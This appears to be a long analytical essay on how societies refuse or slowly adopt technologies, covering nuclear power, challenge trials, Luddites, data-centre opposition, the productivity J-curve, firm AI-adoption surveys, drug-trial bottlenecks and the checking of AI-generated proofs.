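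AI Impacts calculates that moving 20% of US electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year, assuming that lighter regulation would make nuclear power much cheaper to build. Coal's share had fallen to 20% by 2022, so the switch would have to replace all coal power. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

France also had anti-nuclear protests, yet it gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The government announced its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, so opponents had no vote in which to defeat it. Public dislike of a technology seems to matter much less when the public has no way to stop it.

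### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, which can give an answer in about two months. Researchers have done this for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered through the campaign group 1DaySooner, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

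The objection came from medical ethics. Committees called institutional review boards enforce it in the United States. Congress created them in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers can't appeal against a board's decision. If a volunteer dies in a trial, the board that approved it can expect public blame, but few people will thank the board if a vaccine arrives early. Refusing is therefore safer for the board, even if the delay kills many people elsewhere.

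AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by two months. This would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives by one method, but a second method gives only about 20,000 lives saved. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with estimates ranging from one to eight months saved and from 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life gained.

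The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020. But AI Impacts reports that preparation, which includes producing the virus to a medical standard and finding a suitable dose, usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take eight months at best. If researchers had started in March 2020 and needed eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in January 2021, after Pfizer published its results in November 2020. So the refusal may have made very little difference in this pandemic, unless researchers could have prepared in advance or skipped some of the precautions.

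Other refusals of medical research lasted much longer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But we don't know whether earlier trials would have led to a vaccine that worked.

### Korzekwa's lessons

Korzekwa thinks the most important lesson for AI is that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when regulations back them up. If Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its business, on top of any fine. Norms vary by country, though, which is why a reactor can be acceptable in France and illegal in Italy.

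A few scientists can have great influence while a technology is new, as Crutzen's article shows. Later, memorable disasters shape opinion, often for decades, and people don't always draw the obvious lesson from them. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all.

Korzekwa also found that preventing people from using a technology slows its development. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant percentage. Then regulation and protests reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Costs rose, which further discouraged construction.

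Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. AI Impacts thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing their vaccines two months sooner. He is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly and most of the benefit would have gone to the public. Companies expect to keep much more of the value that AI creates, so they are probably more tempted to go ahead.

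### Workers who fought machines

People who opposed geoengineering or challenge trials mostly worried about harm to others. Workers have more often resisted machines to protect themselves, and the English machine breakers are the best-known example.

Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, first asked Parliament to enforce a 1551 statute banning a machine called the gig mill. Parliament instead repealed the statute in 1809. From 1811, croppers, stocking makers and weavers, known as Luddites, broke into workshops and smashed machines, but they did not stop the machines from spreading. The government made frame breaking punishable by death, sent about 12,000 troops and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

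Farm labourers did better in the Swing riots of 1830. They broke nearly 400 threshing machines, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé. The courts transported hundreds of rioters to Australia, but many farmers did not replace their machines for years. Farm labour was cheap and plentiful, so a threshing machine saved farmers little, while mill owners stood to gain far more from their machines.

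The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott think that much of the gap between rich and poor countries exists because some groups protect old methods. *Monopoly Rights* (1999) describes an industry where one group has the sole right to supply labour for the existing production method. A firm with a better method has to spend heavily to overcome the group's resistance, so the group can insist on overstaffing without losing its jobs to a competitor. Parente and Prescott calculate that abolishing such rights could roughly triple output with no extra labour or capital.

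This model fits the case of the Bombay spinners who refused to tend more frames, but it fits less well with Gupta's evidence that Bombay, where workers were militant, had the leanest staffing in India. The tripling is the model's estimate of the possible loss from resistance, not a measurement from a real country.

Iron mining gives better evidence. Mines around Lake Superior supplied American steelmakers for decades with little foreign competition. When cheap Brazilian ore threatened that market in the early 1980s, output per hour in the US mines doubled within a few years. In a 2005 study, the economist James Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changing work practices that union contracts had protected. The mines could have made these changes earlier, but workers had little reason to agree to them until their jobs were in danger.

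US dockworkers face less of this pressure, because goods bound for New York have to land somewhere in North America even if ports abroad automate. The International Longshoremen's Association, whose members handle cargo from Maine to Texas, held a three-day strike in October 2024. Its new six-year contract bars fully automated equipment and allows other labour-saving machinery only on terms that protect jobs.

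It isn't clear how much efficiency the contract gives up. McKinsey, a consultancy, reported in 2018 that operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15–35%, but productivity had also fallen, by 7–15%. Dockworkers may be refusing a technology that saves employers money without moving containers any faster.

### When does refusal hold?

Refusal lasted longest where a few people could block a technology and lost little by doing so. A review board could block a trial without losing income, and Italian voters spread the cost of their decision across everyone's electricity bills. The Luddites had lost their legal power to block machines before they started breaking them, and a mill owner who gave in to them would have lost business to one who didn't. A visible harm, such as a reactor accident, helps opponents win over people who would otherwise ignore the issue.

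Fear of a ban can hold back a technology even when no ban exists. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, says English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

Stopping an invention usually requires agreement almost everywhere, since one willing country can develop it for the rest, but a local decision is enough to stop its use in one place. Italy, for example, could refuse to have nuclear reactors but couldn't prevent France from improving them. This suggests that refusing AI will usually affect economic takeoff more than research takeoff, unless opponents can block something the laboratories need.

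Maas identifies three features that helped countries give up technologies in the past: a long development path with nothing profitable along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022, Maas judged all three to be absent or weaker for AI. The first two still are, because several companies already sell AI profitably enough to attract enormous investment, but public aversion has grown a great deal since then.

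### What people say about AI and what they block

Cowen expects opposition to grow as AI visibly changes the world, and many Americans are already wary. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll from October in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow. In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was most worried about job losses, including his own.

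Respondents could give these answers without having to stop using AI or accept slower medical research. About half of them also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, so majority opinion alone hasn't produced a national veto.

Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. The bans may not last, since New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped that policy four months later. Districts also have little control over what students do on their phones at home.

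Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, could matter more. In a June 2026 poll reported by Fortune (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed building one near their homes. Local opposition led to the cancellation of two US projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

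Two other trackers have figures for 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the firm Relae's third-quarter count, which includes only projects that were stopped.

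| Quarter of 2026 | What the tracker counted | Projects | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The first-quarter total roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The second-quarter total was lower, but it equalled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. In the third quarter, local governments rejected seven projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025.

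Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an Arkansas county that passed a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply, although no developer had proposed a specific project. New York has a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause in connecting data centres to the grid.

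None of these counts measures how much less computing power the country will have, because a delay may last only a few months and a company that one county rejects may build in another. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, compared with a forecast of 106 gigawatts for all US data centres by 2035. One year's cancellations equal about 4% of the forecast. Ten years at that rate would equal 44% if developers built none of the cancelled projects elsewhere.

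Local opposition is only one cause of data centre delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, and mentions shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local resistance. Many opponents object mainly to higher electricity bills or the use of local water and land, and people can vote against a nearby data centre while still using AI themselves.

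The evidence shows widespread unease and local obstruction, but it does not yet show a slowdown in AI. If there is a slowdown, opposition to data centres is the most likely cause, because laboratories need computing power however eager their researchers are.

### Is refusal a fault?

Cowen treats resistance as one of the weak inputs that hold progress back, and the deaths from coal pollution support his view. Katja Grace, who also works at AI Impacts, argues that people often slow technologies out of caution, and that this can be reasonable. She compares rejecting an AI that would probably destroy the world to rejecting radioactive toothpaste, neither of which requires hostility to technology in general.

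The usual reply is that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Grace tests this with a game in which two players can each build a powerful weapon, or a powerful AI, by giving up 1 point. If only one builds, it takes 10 points from the other. Building is always better, because a player who builds gains 9 points instead of 0 if the other holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other builds.

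Now suppose there is a probability p that building, by either player or both, destroys everything and costs each player 10. Building alone is then worth

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

This is better than holding back, which is worth 0, only if p is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if p is below 90%.

Grace works through the case where p is 50%. There, and for any p between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other. An agreement to stop can last in that range because neither player gains by breaking it, but a player who expects the other to build should build too. Below 45%, both players have a reason to break the agreement.

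Grace made up these payoffs to show the structure of the problem, and the thresholds depend on them. If destruction counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, copying would become the best choice once p reached about 8%. So people who agree on the logic can disagree about whether to slow down if they differ on how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. A US president who thinks the risk is tiny will see a race with China, while a voter who puts it at 20% may think there is good reason to negotiate.

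Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on whether the objectors have their facts right and on whom the decision harms. Coal kills about 800 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, according to the figures AI Impacts uses, so anyone who chose coal for safety was badly wrong. The dockworkers are probably right about their jobs, but importers and shoppers may pay for protecting them. When a challenge trial is refused, people who might die waiting for a vaccine have no say, even though the volunteers accept the risk.

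Caution about AI can also restrict the wrong technology. Grace argues that even ignorant regulation is good at slowing things down. That helps someone who wants less AI of every kind, but a rule that keeps a diagnostic tool out of a hospital does little to stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system, and patients may die without the tool.

Grace expects any pause in AI to be temporary by default, which would mean that refusing AI sacrifices less than it appears to. Nuclear power in Italy is a discouraging precedent. In 2008 Italians elected a government that wanted to build reactors again, and it began planning them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, 94% of voters rejected the plan in another referendum.

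## How long do organisations take to make use of a new technology?

Electric motors were probably first used in factories in 1883, and American printers and clothing makers soon bought them because they were clean and ran at a steady speed. Yet US manufacturing as a whole gained little from electric power until the 1920s. Economists often use this delay as a guide to how long willing organisations will take to benefit from AI.

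### One big motor, then many small ones

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories ran before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day even if only a few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, work stopped in the entire room.

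The first factory owners to use electricity on a large scale replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked much as before. Later factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, factories gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

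With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order the work required. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories could also have a single storey and lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting. Materials moved through faster, and one department could shut down for changes while the others kept running. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a motor got almost none of these benefits.

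Electricity supplied just over half of the power in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Output per hour of work rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next.

In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *Computer And Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that people could have said the same in 1900 about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

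David and Wright attribute factories' slow adoption of electric power largely to the fact that replacing a serviceable plant didn't pay, so the forty-year delay doesn't show that owners needed that long to rethink their factories. An owner with a good steam-powered mill could sensibly wait for it to wear out before building an electric one. Power from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Wages also rose steeply once mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave firms another reason to reorganise.

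*Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024) challenges the forty-year figure more directly. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues compared power-intensive industries with industries that used little power, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. Near the plants, where electricity was cheap, the power-intensive industries were already gaining productivity relative to the others by 1900. By 1920 this relative gain was about 10% larger than it was far from the plants. The power-intensive industries also changed their equipment and mix of workers within ten years. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, likewise found that individual factories in North Carolina became more productive than their neighbours when they electrified.

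So a large part of the national delay probably came from waiting for cheap power. AI users shouldn't have to wait as long, since they can reach a model through computers they already own, and the cost of running models is falling quickly. They still have to reorganise, but evidence from places with cheap electricity suggests this can take closer to ten years than forty.

### Why output can seem to fall at first

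When a widely useful technology arrives, firms usually have to train people and redesign their work before they benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that accountants record the cost of this effort but rarely count the result as an investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI. Statisticians would count an office built by those ten people as output, but they don't count the redesign, so measured output falls to 90 and productivity seems to drop by 10%. After two years the redesign is finished, all 100 people return to ordinary work, and the firm produces 115 units a year.

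Measured productivity has now risen 28% from its low point. That exaggerates the improvement, because the firm was never as unproductive as it looked. Even the 15% gain over the starting point includes the return on two years of work that nobody recorded as capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips below the true figure and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the dip in measured productivity could last well over a decade, so weak productivity figures can't show that AI is useless. But a theory that predicts disappointing figures now and better ones later is hard to prove wrong until later figures are available, so testing it now requires evidence from inside firms.

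### What happened when US factories adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for the J-curve in two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021 (*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, 2025). Both years were before ChatGPT, so AI here means systems such as machine vision, AI-enabled robots and software that learns to forecast sales. By 2021 about 23% of plants used some form of AI, mostly for a small part of their work.

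Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. For each standard deviation of extra AI use, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower than at otherwise similar plants. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of 44%. It uses differences in AI use between plants that did and did not report a shortage of AI expertise, and assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through AI. McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having such expertise. The estimate is implausibly large even for those plants, and is more convincing as evidence that AI lowered their productivity than as a measure of how much.

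Accounting effects alone do not explain the losses. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, that had previously worked well. Bloom's consultants had spent months teaching similar practices to Indian weavers.

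Over the following years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger plants, using AI more by one standard deviation was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Greater AI use was also associated with 0.8% growth in firms' employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. These comparisons leave out firms that closed, so they probably make adoption look somewhat safer than it was. McElheran and colleagues also couldn't establish when the gains began to exceed the losses.

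The 2021 survey asked plant managers what prevented or delayed their use of AI:

| Obstacle | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| Difficulty finding a use for it | 28% |
| Lack of AI expertise at the plant | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
| Uncertainty about regulations or standards | 1% |

Few managers blamed their workers or the government, although the workers might have answered differently. The two most common answers, having no use for AI and cost, are ambiguous. A manager who couldn't find a use for AI may have lacked imagination, or may have run a plant where AI had little to offer in 2021. Cost could mean the price of the software or the expense of the other changes needed to use it.

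### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of history into a general forecast in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In slides based on the essay, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides progress into stages:

- Researchers invent better methods, such as large language models.
- Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
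- Early users try the products, for example by making simple apps for themselves.
- People and organisations adapt, changing how they work to suit the technology.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan also sees a big gap between models and products, because a model can score well on tests without making a useful product. Adaptation is only as fast as the change in people, firms and institutions, so he and Kapoor expect the largest effects to arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word "normal" doesn't mean they expect AI to be unimportant.

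Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They present the core of their thesis as a framework for how AI affects society, and call this a very weak claim. They also stress that slow effects can still be surprising. Few people had predicted how many users would form relationships with AI companions, whereas a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived.

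The restatement makes the thesis easier to defend but harder to test. Almost everyone agrees that people and institutions influence what a technology does, and they would still do so if AI transformed the economy in five years. Evidence could contradict only the forecast that the transformation will take decades.

Scott Alexander's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to the essay on the grounds that professionals can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. Unlike a weaver in Taftville, who couldn't bring her own electric motor to work, a lawyer can open ChatGPT on her phone. A weaker criticism, from oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it isn't a reason to think the essay wrong.

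In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If institutions do useful work, some of the time that firms spend adapting to a new technology is necessary to keep that work going.

### A billion users, but a fifth of firms

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

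Firms have been slower. The best US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to its AI questions, although only around 10% of the businesses asked took part. Surveys give quite different answers depending on whom they count:

| Who was counted | Period | Share using AI |
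|---|---|---|
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms | Second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% |

The weighted figure, from Bonney and colleagues, is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. The figure for workers comes from a separate survey, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares with the Census data. The last figure comes from a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed reported on.

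If firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, but 41% of workers use it in their jobs, then at least 9% of workers must use it at firms that say they don't use it. The surveys define use differently, so the true number may be smaller, but the gap supports Alexander's point. That point has limits, though, because an employee who quietly uses a chatbot can speed up her own tasks but can't redesign her department.

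Part of the rise in firms' reported AI use in late 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. Federal Reserve (2026) figures show that the share of firms using AI doubled from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year. But in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking only about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Use was already growing fast under the old wording, by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, under the new wording, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May.

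Most firms that use AI do not use it for much. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 8% of all US firms used it more widely. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a few. Workers who used generative AI mostly wrote or edited text with it. Most of these firms have added AI without reorganising their work, like the factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts.

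### What the productivity figures show

In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). These figures measure the effect of spending money on AI, not of using it. Furman thinks AI has begun to help productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

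US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Syverson points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI can't be the only cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), finds that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the acceleration mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread.

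Syverson also found that productivity growth picked up somewhat more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It would be more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, but he warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern. The evidence was much clearer in the 1920s, when productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

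Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms used their existing workers and equipment. One good year is weak evidence either way, because productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point between years.

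### How wide use can produce small gains

A weekly user may ask ChatGPT for one recipe, which does nothing for GDP. Even use at work has to pass through several fractions before it affects national productivity. Suppose that 41% of workers use AI, that it helps with 10% of their working hours, and that they get 15% more done in those hours, the average gain among the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson's study. The total gain is

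0.41 × 0.10 × 0.15 ≈ 0.6%

Spread over three years, this adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which would be almost invisible in the statistics. The 10% is a guess, but the result is close to Furman's July 2026 estimate, reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026), that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019.

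If firms reorganised so that 80% of workers used AI for half of their hours and got 30% more done in those hours, the same calculation would give a gain of 12%. Spread over ten years, that would add more than a percentage point a year, about twice what Cowen expects from AI.

Some of the current gain may also be hidden in the dip of the J-curve, but only a limited amount. Statistics miss growth only to the extent that unrecorded investment increases from one year to the next. One per cent of US GDP is about $340 billion, so to hide a full percentage point of growth, firms would have to spend that much more on reorganisation than they did the year before. To hide another point the year after, they would have to increase spending by the same amount again. This seems very unlikely when most firms don't use AI and most of those that do use it in only a few functions. The J-curve could not plausibly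 be hiding a boom, though it could be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth.

### Slow reorganisation or weak usefulness?

Small gains from AI could mean that firms need time to reorganise, or that it isn't very useful to most of them. Tracking early adopters could help show which is true. If reorganisation is the obstacle, early adopters should pull further ahead each year, especially those that changed how they work. If AI isn't very useful, their gains should level off quickly, and many will probably stop using it.

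The factory data support the explanation that firms reorganise slowly, since early adopters lost ground at first and later grew faster. Younger plants also did better than older ones, as they would if old routines were the problem. But that evidence concerns an earlier kind of AI in one sector. Furman described a similar pattern in firms today, telling reporters that some are losing productivity while they learn, most have not really started, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. If he is right, what the successful 10% did differently matters more than the national average.

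Other things equal, better models should quickly raise the gains of firms that change nothing else if the models' limited usefulness is what holds those gains back, but should help much less if the obstacle is how the firms are organised. But models and organisations are changing at the same time, so if productivity rises next year, we won't be able to tell which change was responsible. Furman thinks that firms use only a small part of what current models can do, and that productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

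Existing surveys can't settle the question, because they mostly record whether a firm uses AI and for which tasks. A survey in 1900 that recorded whether factories had an electric motor would have grouped the Taftville mill with factories that had a motor on every machine. Researchers would learn more by following the same firms for several years and asking which jobs, procedures and reporting lines they had changed.

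## What happens when people must check or approve what AI produces?

A firm that has reorganised around AI may still have to wait for somebody to check the results. Suppose a country can run trials of 50 new drugs a year and 10% of them succeed, so patients get five new drugs a year. If AI supplies 500 candidates a year instead of 50 and nothing else changes, patients still get five. The 450 candidates left untested each year join a queue. After ten years the queue holds 4,500 drugs, which would take 90 years to test.

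AI can still help by choosing better candidates. If it raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same 50 trials yield ten drugs. It doesn't have to choose very well to do this. Suppose 50 of the 500 available candidates would work. A screening method that keeps 90% of the good candidates and 40% of the bad ones leaves 45 good and 180 bad, so 20% of those that remain would succeed. A method that keeps only 10% of the bad ones leaves 45 of each, and 50 trials then yield about 25 drugs.

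The extra candidates therefore help only if combined with better judgement. If there were just 50 candidates to begin with, the same screening would avoid some failed trials but could not produce more than five drugs.

### Drug trials

Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that a typical new drug took about 13.5 years to develop and launch. Laboratory and animal work took 5.5 years, trials in people 6.5, and approval and launch 1.5. Only about 12% of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market. On these figures, AI that cut laboratory and animal work to one year would reduce the total to nine years. Cutting approval and launch to two months would save another 16 months.

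Human trials take years partly because of biology and partly because of how they are organised, and the balance varies by disease. An antibiotic can show its effect within days, while a drug for Alzheimer's disease may need more than a year. A trial might spend 18 months finding patients, follow each of them for 12 months and take six months to analyse the results. Recruiting at twice as many hospitals would save nine months, and doing the analysis in one month would save five. The trial would then last 22 months instead of 36, but it would still need the 12 months of follow-up.

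So far AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure people. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the completed trials of AI-discovered drugs. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. Ten trials are too few to settle the question, but better choices would help most in phase 2, where most drugs fail.

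Results for individual drugs are mixed too. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group, but each group had only about 18 patients. Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

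Regulators have begun to speed up drug approval. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for priority drugs, which aim to cut its review time from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Dropping a trial saves more time than speeding up the review, and it frees capacity for other drugs. But by the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

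The Covid vaccines show how much people can speed up when they want to. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States 11 months later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. A better design tool could have saved at most two days of those 11 months, though the design drew on years of earlier research.

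Widespread infection also shortened the vaccine trials. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 participants and reached its final result after 170 of them had caught Covid. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long, unless it infected people on purpose. Governments also spent billions of dollars and focused attention on a few products, which they can't do for 500 drugs at once. The vaccines are good evidence that a single urgent project can move ahead of others, but weaker evidence that all projects can move that fast.

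### Proofs that nobody has read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If checking each manuscript took a working week, one expert would need about 15 years to check all 722.

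Mathematicians can hand much of the work of checking proofs to a proof checker. A person or an AI first rewrites the proof in a language such as Lean, in steps so small that a program can confirm each one. Readers then have to trust the program rather than the author, and Lean has had a bug of a kind that could let a false proof through.

Until recently, rewriting a proof so that it could be formally checked was so laborious that few proofs were done and others waited for years. AI changed this within a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September 2026 a group of Anthropic's agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It grew to more than 500 pages, and a complete formal check came only in November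 2026, with the help of AI. The start-up Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

Somebody still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal proof, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, so the greater danger is proving a true statement that differs from the one in the paper. In Axiom's case, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.

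Xena reports that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. With this code, people need to check only the statement and its definitions rather than the whole proof, which saves a great deal of effort but still leaves work for a specialist. For around 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

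Once a proof checker such as Lean accepts a 500-page proof, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they may have no idea why, or whether the method would solve the next problem. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding is the main purpose of mathematics and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". He finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Working through such a solution can be miserable, and other mathematicians give little credit for it.

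People can change the lack of credit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments reward those who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and place less value on being first. It also says that authors must understand their papers, even when a computer has checked the proofs. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks AI laboratories to pay for the work of understanding what they release. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this purpose.

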